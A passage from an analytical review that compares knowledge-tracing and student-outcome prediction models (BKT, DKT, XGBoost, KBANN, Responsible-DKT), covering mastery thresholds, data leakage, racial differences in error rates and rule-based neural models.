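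BKT with extensions also scored lower in a later test. Gervet and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.759 for the fully extended version on ASSISTments 2009–10, well below the 0.83 in Khajah and colleagues' test. Khajah and colleagues used Piech and colleagues' division of the data and don't mention removing repeated rows, so repeats may have raised that score as well. On the cleaned data, extended BKT and DKT are still level (0.759 and 0.757), but extended BKT takes days to train on large data sets, while logistic regression and DKT take less than two minutes.

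### The first two attempts

An overall AUC also doesn't show at which attempts a model predicts well. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate AUC for each attempt at a skill. They used ASSISTments records from 2019 to 2024 for the four most practised skills and kept only students who had tried a skill at least eight times. This left 4,743 students and about 390,000 answers.

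| Attempt at the skill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.482 | 0.659 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.741 |
| PFA | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.688 | 0.678 | 0.705 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| DKT | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.745 | 0.760 |

DKT led BKT by 0.153 on the first attempt and 0.039 on the second. After that, the lead shrank from about 0.03 to 0.02. A second neural model, which stores its estimates in a separate memory, scored almost the same as DKT. An earlier study of the 2009 data found the same pattern, so it has appeared in two quite different periods of the platform's use.

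BKT and PFA cannot do better than chance on the first attempt at a skill, because each gives every student new to that skill the same prediction, so all pairs are tied. DKT can already use the student's answers on other skills. Scores slightly below 0.5 may be a side effect of the testing method. If the students set aside for testing are strong, those left for training are a little weaker than average, so the model slightly underestimates the test group.

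This advantage does not require a neural network. Gervet and colleagues' logistic regression counts a student's right and wrong answers on all skills, and Schmucker and colleagues trained a separate regression for students who had just started. Zhang and colleagues tested neither, so their study shows how much accuracy BKT and PFA lose by ignoring other skills, but not how much a stronger readable model would lose.

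These students solved an average of 26 problems per skill, so the first two make up about 8% of their answers. Prediction errors on those two do little harm if the software only needs to decide when a student can stop practising. They matter more if it decides whether the student needs to practise the skill at all, because it then relies on the first prediction.

Question format affected the scores more than the choice of model did. DKT scored 0.808 on fill-in questions and 0.695 on multiple-choice questions with one right option, while BKT scored 0.768 and 0.654. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students guess more on multiple-choice questions, which would make their answers harder for any model to predict.

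### The same threshold, different decisions

Most tutoring software compares the model's output with a threshold, traditionally 0.95 for BKT, to decide whether a student should advance. Meng and colleagues applied twelve thresholds to their six models and counted how many student-skill sequences (one student's work on one skill) reached each threshold. On ASSISTments, 88.9% of sequences reached a threshold of 0.80 under BKT, compared with 11.3% under DKT.

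The main reason is that BKT estimates the probability of mastery, while DKT estimates the probability that the next answer will be right, which is often lower because of slips. If students who know a skill slip 25% of the time, their probability of a right answer can never rise above 0.75, so even they would not reach a threshold of 0.80.

Meng and colleagues also smoothed the neural models' predictions, but not those of BKT or PFA, using a running average that gives 30% of the weight to the newest prediction and 70% to the previous average. This kind of smoothing would delay the point at which Mia, the pupil practising fractions, passes 0.80. With the BKT parameters used for her earlier, her probability of mastery rises from 0.30 to 0.69 after one right answer and to 0.92 after two. Her probability of answering the next question correctly also passes 0.80 after two right answers. But a running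 average of these next-answer predictions starts at 0.41, rises through 0.49, 0.60, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.79, and reaches 0.83 only after six right answers in a row. ASSISTments in 2009 usually moved students on after three, so Mia's record would have ended before her average passed 0.80.

PFA helps to separate these causes. It is a readable model, but like DKT it predicts the next answer, and Meng and colleagues did not smooth its output. PFA let 33.2% of sequences advance, much closer to DKT than to BKT. The large difference between BKT and DKT therefore comes mostly from what each model's output means and how the researchers processed it, and has little to do with whether a model is neural or readable.

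BKT's 88.9% does not prove that its teaching decisions were good either. The sequences that advanced did so after an average of 1.4 answers. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed students' success on their next five answers by only 0.004, so the threshold hardly distinguished between students. Under DKT, the same change raised later success by 0.131, apparently largely because only the strongest students still qualified. On the database course, which has 13 skills and a high share of correct answers, every sequence reached 0.80 under all the neural models.

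The best threshold also depends on what a school wants. Meng and colleagues scored each threshold by students' later success, minus penalties for extra practice and for sequences that never advanced. In half of the 30 penalty combinations they tried, the best thresholds for BKT and for the neural models differed by more than 0.10. Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later success between students with strong and weak records. In one case, the strongest quarter of students advanced 3.26 times as often as the weakest quarter. The researchers used existing records and did not assign students to thresholds, so they cannot say how much students would have learned from the extra practice.

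A company that replaced BKT with DKT to gain a few points of AUC, without changing the threshold, could thus keep most of its students practising skills they already knew. Pavlik and Eglington doubt that raising AUC from, say, 0.85 to 0.88 would change many teaching decisions. Gervet and colleagues think today's tutoring systems are weaker in their rules for choosing exercises, and in the lists of skills behind those rules, than in their prediction models.

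### Language models as predictors

Large language models could in principle predict answers too. A developer can describe a student's past answers in words and ask for the probability that the next one will be right, or train the model further on such records, which is called fine-tuning. Hooshyar and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment in which some of them compared an open-source language model with DKT on a large public data set. Fine-tuning improved the language model, but it still predicted less accurately than DKT. It made larger errors early in a student's work, and its estimates of mastery were unstable and sometimes moved in the wrong direction, for example falling after a right answer. (DKT does this at times as well.)

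They also cite Borchers and Shou (2025), who removed important information about the learner from the prompts of language models acting as tutors. The tutors' responses hardly changed, which suggests that the models made little use of that information. The study tested tutoring rather than prediction, but a model that makes little use of a student's history would presumably also predict the student's answers poorly.

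The 2025 experiment tested only one open-source model, and its result may no longer hold for the leading language models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Compared with DKT, they might do best on questions that no student has answered yet. DKT identifies a question only by its label, so it has no basis for estimating a new question's difficulty. Gervet and colleagues did not test new questions. A language model can process the question's text and may identify the error behind a wrong answer, much as BUGGY did for subtraction. The newer ASSISTments data that Zhang and colleagues used include the text of both the questions and the students' answers, so researchers can now test whether this text improves predictions.

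## Comparisons on school and college records: predicting grades and dropout

A registrar's file usually has one row per student, with a few dozen columns such as last year's grades, absences, credits attempted and financial aid, whereas tutoring software may record a thousand answers from one student. Staff already know what each column means. Each student has only one outcome to predict, such as a final mark or a degree, and it may be years away. Rudin expects readable models to do well under these conditions.

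These comparisons can rest on very few students. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 48 variables on 720 students who started at a private American university in 2021, of whom 192 left. Setting aside a fifth of the students for testing puts about 38 leavers in the test set. Researchers at three universities built their own models, which found 41%, 42% and 37% of the leavers. The best and worst results differ by only about two students. The Estonian mathematics study trained its models on even fewer pupils, 349. To detect a difference of one or two percentage points between models, researchers need far more students than most colleges have.

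### Six models of 331,254 students

In *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues compared six ways of predicting whether a student at Virginia's community colleges would earn any college credential within six years; 34% did. Three were regressions: ordinary least squares, which adds up weighted inputs, logistic regression, and a Cox model, which predicts when an event will happen. The others were a random forest, XGBoost and a recurrent neural network, the type of model behind DKT. Their 2021 article in Education Next gives each model's AUC and estimates how many correct predictions each would make at a college with 33,000 students.

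| Model | AUC | Correct predictions out of 33,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.878 | 27,119 |
| Logistic regression | 0.882 | 123 more |
| Cox model | 0.879 | about 85 fewer |
| Random forest | 0.889 | about 85 fewer |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 681 more |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.896 | 287 more |

The best model, XGBoost, correctly predicts outcomes for about 2% more of the students than the simplest one. Education Next cites an estimate that colleges each spend $300,000 a year on predictive analytics. If a college spent that much to replace ordinary least squares with XGBoost, each extra correct prediction would cost about $440, not including the cost of helping students. XGBoost is free, so a college with its own analyst could avoid most of this cost. The random forest has a higher AUC than any of the regressions but makes fewer correct predictions than two of them, so the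 models' ranking depends on the measure.

The choice of data made more difference than the choice of model. Bird and colleagues first trained ordinary least squares on basic columns from students' whole records, up to graduation or the six-year limit, and got an AUC of 0.761. But colleges make predictions about students who are still enrolled and whose records are incomplete. When the researchers cut off the training records at random points to match how long current students had been enrolled, the AUC rose to 0.811. Adding more detailed columns, such as grades in each term and whether they were rising or falling, raised it to 0.877. Together, the two changes raised the AUC by 0.116, nearly five times the 0.024 gap between ordinary least squares and XGBoost. Researchers who had compared a regression trained on the basic columns from whole records with XGBoost trained on the detailed columns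 would have found a gap of 0.141, and might have credited all of it to XGBoost.

The models have similar AUCs but identify different students as most at risk. Of the students whom ordinary least squares places in the riskiest tenth, logistic regression places 86% there too. But of the students whom the random forest places in the riskiest tenth, the neural network places only half there. A college of 33,000 students that contacted the riskiest 3,300 would therefore replace about 1,650 names if it switched from the random forest to the neural network, compared with about 460 if it switched between the two regressions. In the third-riskiest tenth, the overlap is below 70% for every pair of models.

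Some of these disagreements are small. If one model places a student at the 9th percentile and another at the 11th, the student falls into different tenths even though the models rank them almost the same. But if a college can contact only a tenth of its students, that small difference decides whether this student gets a call. This is an example of the Rashomon effect. Bird and colleagues found that the complex models produced less stable rankings and were more sensitive to the choice of variables, students and colleges.

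### The Fragile Families Challenge

A comparison by a single team cannot show whether somebody else could have built a better model. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, addressed this by inviting other researchers to compete. They used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grade point average. They saw the outcomes for half the families. The organisers withheld the rest and reserved some for the final scoring.

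In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a child's actual grade average, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the mean in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the mean for every child scores 0. The best score for grades was about 0.2. Since errors enter the formula squared, this reduces the typical error by only about 11%. If predicting the mean for everyone were typically off by 0.70 grade points, the best model would be off by about 0.63.

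The organisers also ran a linear regression with only four variables, chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and a measure of the child's school performance at age nine. It scored only slightly below the best entry and above many of the others. The teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The same children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades, were hard for every team to predict, and the choice of technique made little difference.

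These results suggest that most of what determined the children's grades was either missing from the data or unpredictable, in which case no model could have done much better. They are weaker evidence about what neural networks could do with more data, because the teams had about six variables for every family whose outcomes they could see, and complicated models overfit easily when variables outnumber families. The grades were also self-reported, and a child's life can change a lot in six years. The Virginia models could use college grades from recent terms, which probably explains much of their better performance.

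### What school staff could do with a readable model

The case for a readable model also depends on people being able to use what they read. Bell and colleagues tested both this and accuracy. On their Portuguese school records, logistic regression came close to XGBoost and beat the other two black boxes they tried, random forests and a variant called extra trees. They then recruited 168 people working in American schools and showed each two systems for predicting which students would fail. One was a black box, with or without SHAP explanations, and the other was a decision tree or a linear regression. Every participant saw a summary of which inputs mattered most overall, along with the tree's diagram or the regression's formula.

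For each system, participants saw a student's profile and guessed what the system would predict. They then saw another profile with the system's prediction and named the input that mattered most to the system overall. On both tasks, they did about as well with the black boxes as with the readable models. They guessed predictions best with the black box without SHAP, which came with the least information. Many participants with a decision tree named the input at the top of the diagram as the most important, even where the summary showed otherwise. Participants also found the readable models more confusing.

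This result is a reason not to assume that a school can use a model just because staff can read it. Still, the test favored the black boxes. The summary already contained the answer to the second task, so participants did not have to understand how the model worked. They also attempted each task only once per system, in a survey that took about nine minutes, and no real student depended on their answers. An adviser who has used the same tree for a year might do much better. Anticipating a prediction also differs from checking one. A teacher can use the tree to find the exact condition that led to a wrong flag, but cannot do this with the summary of a random forest.

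The black box shown to people in the survey, a random forest, was also no more accurate than the linear regression. Both had an accuracy of 0.87 and a precision of 0.70 among the riskiest quarter of students. A school choosing between them would not have had to give up any accuracy for a readable model.

### Where boosted trees and neural networks gain

XGBoost's lead in Virginia was small, but with 331,254 students it is unlikely to be due to chance. The neural network also beat all three regressions. A college system of that size might reasonably want the extra correct predictions.

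The evidence from online courses is more mixed. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* compared 14 models on records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Some models received one row per student per week, and others a single summary of the first weeks. Among the models using the early summary, a random survival forest ranked students best and had the lowest prediction error. Among those using weekly rows, a Poisson regression that treats the risk of leaving as constant within each period had the lowest error, though five models were very close. The paper calls these rankings "directional signals" because they were uncertain when the researchers resampled the data. In all the models, students' recent activity was more informative than their background, and a regression can also use that activity once it is arranged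 in weekly rows.

Older reviews can exaggerate the gains from complex models. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* lists typical accuracies of 68–75% for dropout studies from 2000 to 2010, 75–82% for the next five years, and 82–87% for the deep networks that followed. But the data changed too. The first group of studies mainly used grades and credits, the second added activity on learning platforms, and the third used whole click sequences. The studies also covered different students, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the networks.

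*Beyond Classical and Contemporary Models* (Mihoubi, Zerkouk and Chikhaoui, 2025) reports a larger gain on a public data set of 4,423 Portuguese students. Its neural network combines the usual columns with students' written comments, and the paper reports an accuracy of 89%, 7% better than conventional models. But the original data set contains no comments. The researchers added 22,115, exactly five per student, and their published files include scripts for generating the data. If those scripts used the student's outcome to decide whether a comment should sound discouraged, the network could infer the outcome from the comment. Even if they did not, the result would be little evidence of how much real comments improve predictions.

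In a comparison on 110 general data sets of about this size, each with fewer than 10,000 rows and at most 50 columns, regressions that drop unhelpful columns predicted about as well as random forests, support vector machines, boosted trees and neural networks, or better. The black-box models had little tuning, so an expert might have got better predictions from them, and the neural networks were of an old and simple kind. TabPFN, a newer network that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat boosted trees on small data sets in their own tests in 2025. Most college files are small tables, so the old rule that neural networks do poorly on them may no longer hold. It would be useful to compare newer networks with a good regression on student records.

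### How results come out too high

Leakage means that a model receives information in testing that it would not have in real use, often from a column updated after the prediction date. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* also warns against columns that stand in for the outcome, such as the number of semesters a student completed, and against including the test students when preparing the data, for example when filling in missing values. Leakage inflated the scores on Bell and colleagues' Portuguese records because the counts of absences and failed courses covered all three years, including the one the models were predicting.

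Suppose a college wants to predict each October which of its 1,000 new students will leave before the next autumn. Last year 200 left, 80 of them in January. The analyst trains a model on last year's file, downloaded in July. Its column for credits attempted that year shows 30 for the students who left in January and 60 for everyone else.

Suppose the other columns alone give an AUC of 0.70. With the credits column, the model can rank all 80 January leavers above all 800 students who stayed. These leavers account for 40% of the pairs that AUC compares, and the model now gets all of those right. If it still gets 70% of the remaining pairs right, the AUC is

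0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82

In October, however, every new student is registered for 60 credits, so the column is useless and the AUC falls back to 0.70 at best. The predicted risks are also too low. Among last year's students with 60 credits, only 120 of 920 left, or 13%, so the model predicts that about 130 of the new students will leave, but the real number is probably nearer 200.

Bell and colleagues argue that their leak does not affect the comparison because both black boxes and readable models benefit from it, but a leak can help both and still change the gap between them. If a second model in the example had an AUC of 0.75 without the leak, the leak would raise it to 0.85, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 0.05 to 0.03. A leak can also widen the gap if it shows up only in a combination of columns that boosted trees can find and a plain regression cannot. The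 one-point difference in their data could therefore be too small or too large. A readable model makes a leak easier to spot. A registrar who saw "credits attempted below 60" at the top of a decision tree would probably question whether the college could have known that in October.

The best protection against predictors that already reflect the outcome is to fix a date and remove everything recorded after it. Paz (2026), in *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout*, does this for 16,868 Argentine engineering students. He counts the subjects each student had passed by the end of the second term, includes only students who got that far, and then looks at who dropped out within three years. He estimates that passing at most one subject raised the probability of dropping out by about 25 percentage points. An adviser could check the number of subjects passed without using a model.

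Random splits can inflate results even when every column is clean. Suppose a file covers students who started between 2016 and 2020, and an analyst sets aside a random fifth of them for testing. The model then learns from classmates of the test students, who had the same teachers, fees and grading rules. In real use it must predict for a new year, when some of these may have changed. Training on the earlier years and testing on the latest one is closer to real use. This is harder when the outcome is graduation within six years, because the newest students with known results started at least six years ago. If a file has one row per student per week, splitting it by row can also put the same student in both the training and test data.

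A comparison can also exaggerate a model's lead by using a weak rival, as when XGBoost is compared only with Bell and colleagues' decision tree. The comparison on 110 data sets may instead underrate black-box models because nobody had tuned them carefully.

### Error rates by racial group

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes about different students. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences using data from a national study of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The researchers used 27 common predictors, including grades, family background and school features, to predict which of the students who went on to a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree. They tried a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates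 two groups), each on 30 random splits of the data. Accuracy averaged 77% and did not differ significantly among the four models.

For the random forest, they give the error rates of each group:

| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Wrongly predicted to fail, among those who earned one | Wrongly predicted to succeed, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
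| Asian or Pacific Islander | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |

The model was thus much more likely to predict failure for successful Black and Hispanic students than for successful White and Asian students. By Gándara and colleagues' figures, the forest was wrong about equally often in every group, although they conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. Combining each group's error rates with its graduation rate gives about 73% correct predictions for White students, 75% for Black students, and 76% for Asian and Hispanic students. The errors about White and Asian students were mostly false predictions of success, while those about Black and Hispanic students were more evenly divided between false predictions of success and of failure.

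Whether this harms a student depends on what the college does with the prediction. If the college used the forest for admissions, it would turn away more Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used the forest to offer tutoring, it would miss about two thirds of the White students who were not going to finish, and offer help to more Black and Hispanic students who did not need it. Even unneeded help could do harm, because Education Next warns that being labelled "at risk" can weaken a student's sense of belonging at college.

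All four models favoured White and Asian students, though the size of these gaps varied by model. The gap in predicted success was larger for Black students than for Hispanic students, especially with logistic regression and the support vector machine, so the regression's readability did not make it fairer. Removing race from the data does not solve the problem either. In Virginia, leaving out all demographic columns barely changed accuracy, because columns such as grades carry much of the same information. Black students there had a grade average of 2.13, compared with 2.63 for other students.

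Gándara and colleagues also tried four techniques for reducing the gaps. Giving more weight to successful Black and Hispanic students during training barely helped. The most effective technique built a fairness requirement into training, but it still left part of the gap. Most of the techniques lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but one raised it by 10 to 17 points. That is surprising for a method that adds a restriction, and a college should find out why it happened before relying on the method.

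The direction of the bias can differ between studies. Bird, Castleman and Song (2025), in *Are algorithms biased in education?*, examined two models, one predicting whether community college students would complete a course and the other whether they would complete a degree. If a college used either model to decide who gets extra support, fewer Black students near the cut-off would receive it because of the bias. The size of the bias also depended on the cut-off, so a college would have to check for bias again whenever it changed the number of students it could help.

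## Experiments with models that combine rules and neural networks

A school can use a neural-symbolic model, which combines rules with a neural network. Researchers who build these models hope that the rules will improve the network's predictions by supplying knowledge that a small set of student records lacks, and that people will be able to read the rules to find out how the network reached a prediction. Researchers need to test these benefits separately, because a rule can improve a network's predictions without making the network easier to understand.

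### From a rule to weights and a bias

KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which Towell and Shavlik described in 1994, uses rules to build a network before any training starts. Take the college's third rule: if attendance is poor and the student is behind with work, then the student is at risk. KBANN creates one artificial neuron for the conclusion and links it to the two conditions. Suppose each link gets a weight of 4. The neuron also needs a bias, a constant that sets how much evidence it takes to switch it on. With *n* conditions and a weight of ω, a bias of −(*n* − ½)ω puts the dividing line halfway between meeting all the conditions and missing one. Here that is −1.5 × 4 = −6, so

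risk = σ(4 × poor attendance + 4 × behind with work − 6)

The neuron approximates a logical "and", with outputs between 0 and 1. If both conditions are true (1 each), the sum is 2 and the output is 0.88. If only one is true, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12. If neither is true, the output is 0.002.

The two conditions are themselves the conclusions of rules 1 and 2. Each becomes a neuron in the layer below, with one link of weight 4 and a bias of −2. Ana meets both conditions, but each of these neurons gives 0.88 instead of 1, so the risk neuron gives 0.74. A long chain of rules therefore loses some certainty at every step. If two rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own neuron and adds another that switches on when either of them does.

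KBANN then adds inputs that no rule mentions, some extra neurons, and links with weights close to zero between neighbouring layers. Finally, it trains the whole network on student records in the usual way. Training can change any of the weights, including those set from the rules. Suppose the weights of the risk neuron move from 4 and 4 to 4.5 and 1.5, and the bias from −6 to −4. A student who meets both conditions still gets 0.88, but one with poor attendance and no overdue work now gets 0.62. The neuron has largely stopped requiring both conditions, although it is still labelled with the old rule.

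Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Knowledge*, tested KBANN on data from 427 players of AutoThinking, a game in which players steer a mouse through a maze by combining programming steps. The network predicted whether a player's final score would be high or low. The researchers built in three short rules: the score depends on programming concepts and programming skills, the use of loops and conditions indicates knowledge of the concepts, and the use of debugging, simulation and functions indicates the skills.

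KBANN classified 84.7% of the test players correctly, and an ordinary deep network classified 83.5% correctly. These percentages fit a test group of 85 players, of whom KBANN got 72 right and the ordinary network 71. KBANN found 13 of the 16 low scorers and the ordinary network found 12, which accounts for the one-player difference.

The researchers were more interested in what each network relied on. In the training data, the number of small cheese pieces a player collected correlated at 0.887 with a high score, and the ordinary network seemed to depend on it heavily. The researchers call this correlation spurious because a player can collect cheese by luck, without programming skill. But collecting cheese is one of the game's aims and helps a player score highly, so it is a reasonable predictor of the score. If the aim is to measure programming skill, the researchers need to predict a different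 outcome, which rules inside the network cannot provide.

### Three families of model on 453 pupils

The Estonian study, whose balanced results for six ordinary models appeared earlier, gives the fullest comparison of symbolic, sub-symbolic and combined models. In 2018, Grade 3 pupils from 33 schools took a computer-based assessment. They searched for one word among 243, memorised lists of words, sorted photographs into groups, read a text about memorising and answered questions about their motivation. In 2022 the same pupils sat the national mathematics test, which has 31 tasks on facts and procedures and 17 on concepts.

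Hooshyar and colleagues used KBANN to combine rules with a neural network. Their main rule makes the test result depend on motivation, cognition, metacognition (how well pupils judge and steer their own learning) and what pupils had learned during the assessment. Four more rules list the measures for each factor. The cognition rule, for example, includes attention, the number of words memorised and the use of a good reading strategy. These rules contain fairly little knowledge, since they mostly group the measures and have no cut-offs of the kind a teacher might use.

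When the researchers divided the pupils at the average score, so that low and high performers were about equally common, the rules brought no clear advantage. For factual mathematics, the combined model had an AUC of 66%, compared with 70% for logistic regression. For conceptual mathematics, logistic regression was again ahead, by 70% to 69%. The combined model did find the most low performers in factual mathematics, 71% of them, compared with 66% for the plain neural network and 54% for logistic regression. (The figures for logistic regression contain a mistake somewhere. A model that finds 54% of the low performers and 48% of the high ones cannot have an accuracy of 64%, as the study reports.)

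The researchers then counted only the bottom quarter as low performers, which is closer to what a school with limited tutoring would want. That left 125 low performers and 328 others. The published percentages are consistent with a test group of 91 pupils, 25 of them low performers, so the table gives results as numbers of pupils.

| Model | AUC, factual (%) | Low performers found, of 25 | AUC, conceptual (%) | Low performers found, of 25 |
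|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 73 | 12 | 68 | 2 |
| Rule induction | 69 | 8 | 54 | 6 |
| Random forest | 78 | 4 | 68 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 75 | 8 | 65 | 12 |
| Bayesian network | 75 | 9 | 62 | 3 |
| Neural network | 76 | 8 | 68 | 4 |
| Combined model (KBANN) | 79 | 17 | 71 | 19 |

For factual mathematics, the combined model found 68% of the low performers and the random forest 16%, although their AUCs were almost the same (79% and 78%). This is possible because the share found, unlike AUC, depends on the classification threshold.

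### How a threshold of 0.5 can produce the gap

The researchers flagged pupils whose predicted probability of being a low performer was at least 0.5. They chose this threshold because it is standard in the field and makes studies comparable. But only 28% of the pupils were low performers, so a well-calibrated model gives an average risk of 0.28, and a pupil with a risk of 0.45 would not be flagged despite being well above that average. A random forest averages the votes of many trees, which tends to keep its probabilities away from the extremes. It flagged five pupils, four of whom were low performers. The combined model flagged 24 pupils, and 17 of them were low performers.

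Adding 1 to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of each pupil's predicted risk *p* would turn a risk of 0.27 into 0.50 and a risk of 0.35 into 0.59. The order of the pupils would not change, so neither would the AUC, but the forest would now flag every pupil whose original risk was between 0.27 and 0.50. It would find many more low performers and raise more false alarms without using any new information. A school could get the same effect more simply by lowering the threshold.

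A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if missing a struggling pupil is as bad as helping one who did not need it. If a miss is three times as bad, the school should flag a pupil whenever the risk *p* satisfies 3*p* > 1 − *p*, which means whenever it is above 0.25.

A fairer comparison would also flag the forest's 24 highest-risk pupils and count the low performers among them. Judging by the AUCs, the two counts would probably be much closer than 17 and 4, but this is not certain, because two models with the same AUC can differ at a particular point in the ranking. The decision tree can be compared more directly, because it raised about as many false alarms as the combined model (six or seven, compared with seven). It found 12 low performers, five fewer than the combined model. The threshold does not explain this gap, but a difference of five pupils is weak evidence that the combined model is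 better.

The one-point lead in AUC is even weaker evidence, because with 25 low performers and 66 others, an AUC near 79% has a standard error of about six points.

For conceptual mathematics, the combined model flagged 42 of the 91 pupils and found 19 of the 25 low performers. The other 23 flagged pupils were not low performers, and the model's accuracy was 68%, below the 73% that a school would get by flagging nobody. The model may still be useful if the help is easy to provide, such as a short extra worksheet, but it would be a poor choice for a school that could tutor only a quarter of its pupils.

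The clearest sign that the rules helped is that the combined model's AUC was two or three points higher than the plain neural network's in all four tests. However, each difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the tests share the same pupils, so they are not independent confirmations. The two networks also differed in their layers and training. A useful control would be a KBANN network with the same structure, but with the measures assigned to the four groups at random. If it predicted as well as the real one, any improvement would be due to the structure rather than the educational theory.

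### A readable model that overfitted

The same study's rule list shows that a model that learns only from data can do worse on new cases. Its accuracy fell from 81% in training to 67% on new pupils. The list has eleven rules and a final default, which predicts that every remaining pupil will be a high performer. In training, the eleven rules covered 239 of the 349 pupils and classified 222 of them correctly, or 93%. Five of the rules made no mistakes on the 72 pupils they covered. The default applied to the other 110 pupils and was right about 59 of them, or 54%.

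If the default covered the same share of new pupils and was again correct for 54% of them, the eleven rules must have been correct for roughly 73% of theirs, not 93%. A teacher who had trusted those five rules because of their perfect record would have been misled.

One of the five rules predicts a low result for pupils who are not covered by an earlier rule, report strong interest in learning, and remember many words in the second memory task. All 13 such pupils in the training data were low performers. It is hard to see why keen pupils with good memories would do badly in mathematics four years later, so the most likely explanation is chance. Because the list shows the rule, a teacher can question it and remove it. An overfitted neural network may contain many such patterns, and nobody can find them by reading its weights.

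Rules that people supply in advance might prevent some of this, since they bias the model toward certain patterns before it is trained on any pupil data. This is the argument for combining rules with neural networks, and it should be strongest where data are scarce.

### Rules as extra evidence

Responsible-DKT, the 2026 model by Hooshyar and colleagues, adds rules to DKT. The rules stay in the finished model as separate pieces of evidence, whereas in KBANN they shape the network before training. Two right answers in a row on a skill or a question trigger the mastery rule, and three wrong answers trigger the non-mastery rule. Earlier research suggests that students typically need about seven attempts to master a skill, but the researchers chose lower numbers because many student records were short.

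In a simplified form, the prediction is

P(right) = σ(*network* + *w*₁ × *mastered* + *w*₂ × *not mastered*)

where *network* is the score from the recurrent network, and each rule counts as 1 if it has fired and 0 if not. Suppose the network gives Mia a score of 0.4 for her next fractions question, which alone would mean a probability of 0.60. She has just made three mistakes, and *w*₂ is −1.2 (an invented value). The sum is now −0.8 and the probability 0.31. Training sets the weights, so if a rule turns out to be unhelpful, its weight can shrink towards zero.

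The data came from Opiq, a learning platform that Estonian schools use, and covered 167 sixth-grade pupils in September 2021. A score in the bottom quarter counted as a wrong answer. The researchers compared their model, Responsible-DKT, with an ordinary DKT network and with a version of Responsible-DKT without the rules. They also varied how much training data they used and how long the pupils' records were.

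| AUC | Ordinary DKT | Same model without rules | Responsible-DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training data, records cut to 10 answers | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10% of training data, full records | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 50% of training data, full records | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| All training data, full records | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Responsible-DKT ranked answers better with a tenth of the training data than ordinary DKT did with all of it. This is consistent with the rules supplying information that a network would otherwise need data from many pupils to learn. The model also made fewer errors in the first third of pupils' records (14.4% compared with 18.9%), when tutoring software has the least information about each pupil.

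The threshold also affects this comparison, this time making the model with rules look worse. With a tenth of the data and ten answers per pupil, Responsible-DKT had a higher AUC than ordinary DKT, but at a threshold of 0.5 it identified only 18% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% for ordinary DKT. Its accuracy was also lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.84.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the two teaching rules. Responsible-DKT has a third addition, which averages the network's internal representations of a pupil's earlier answers on the same skill or question and uses the result in the prediction. The researchers measured this average as more strongly active than either rule. The version without rules seems to lack the average too, so comparing it with the full model cannot separate the two effects. Performance Factors Analysis has always used something close to an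 average of past results on a skill. Logistic regression on counts of past answers might therefore have captured much of the same gain and stayed readable, but the researchers compared their model only with neural networks.

The rules were partly meant to stop DKT from changing its estimate in the wrong direction, for example by lowering a pupil's predicted success after a right answer. With full records, the share of such changes fell from 44% to 36%. Some of these changes may be sensible, since the next question on the same skill can be harder. The predictions also varied more from one answer to the next.

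These results all come from one platform, one month and one school subject, with 30 pupils in the test group. Those pupils gave 4,428 answers, but answers from the same pupil resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers would. Hooshyar and colleagues list the single data set among the study's limitations and call for tests on other data and against newer models.

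### Numbers with a name

Other researchers give the network an output that teachers already know how to read. Deep-IRT, which Yeung proposed in 2019, uses a neural network with a separate memory to estimate the student's ability and the question's difficulty, then puts both numbers into the IRT formula. If the network estimates Mia's ability at 0.8 and the difficulty at 0.3, her probability of a right answer is σ(0.8 − 0.3), or 0.62. A teacher can follow this last step and work out that a question of difficulty 1.3 would lower the probability to 0.38. But the network's estimate of 0.8 is as hard to explain as the output of any other neural network.

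Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *RegKT*, put IRT into the loss function instead, the quantity that training tries to make small. They first fit a simple IRT model to the training students, which gives each student *i* one ability θᵢ. Their network is DKT with one extra output *v*, an estimate of ability after each answer. Training then minimises

prediction error + ε × (distance between the last *v* and θᵢ)

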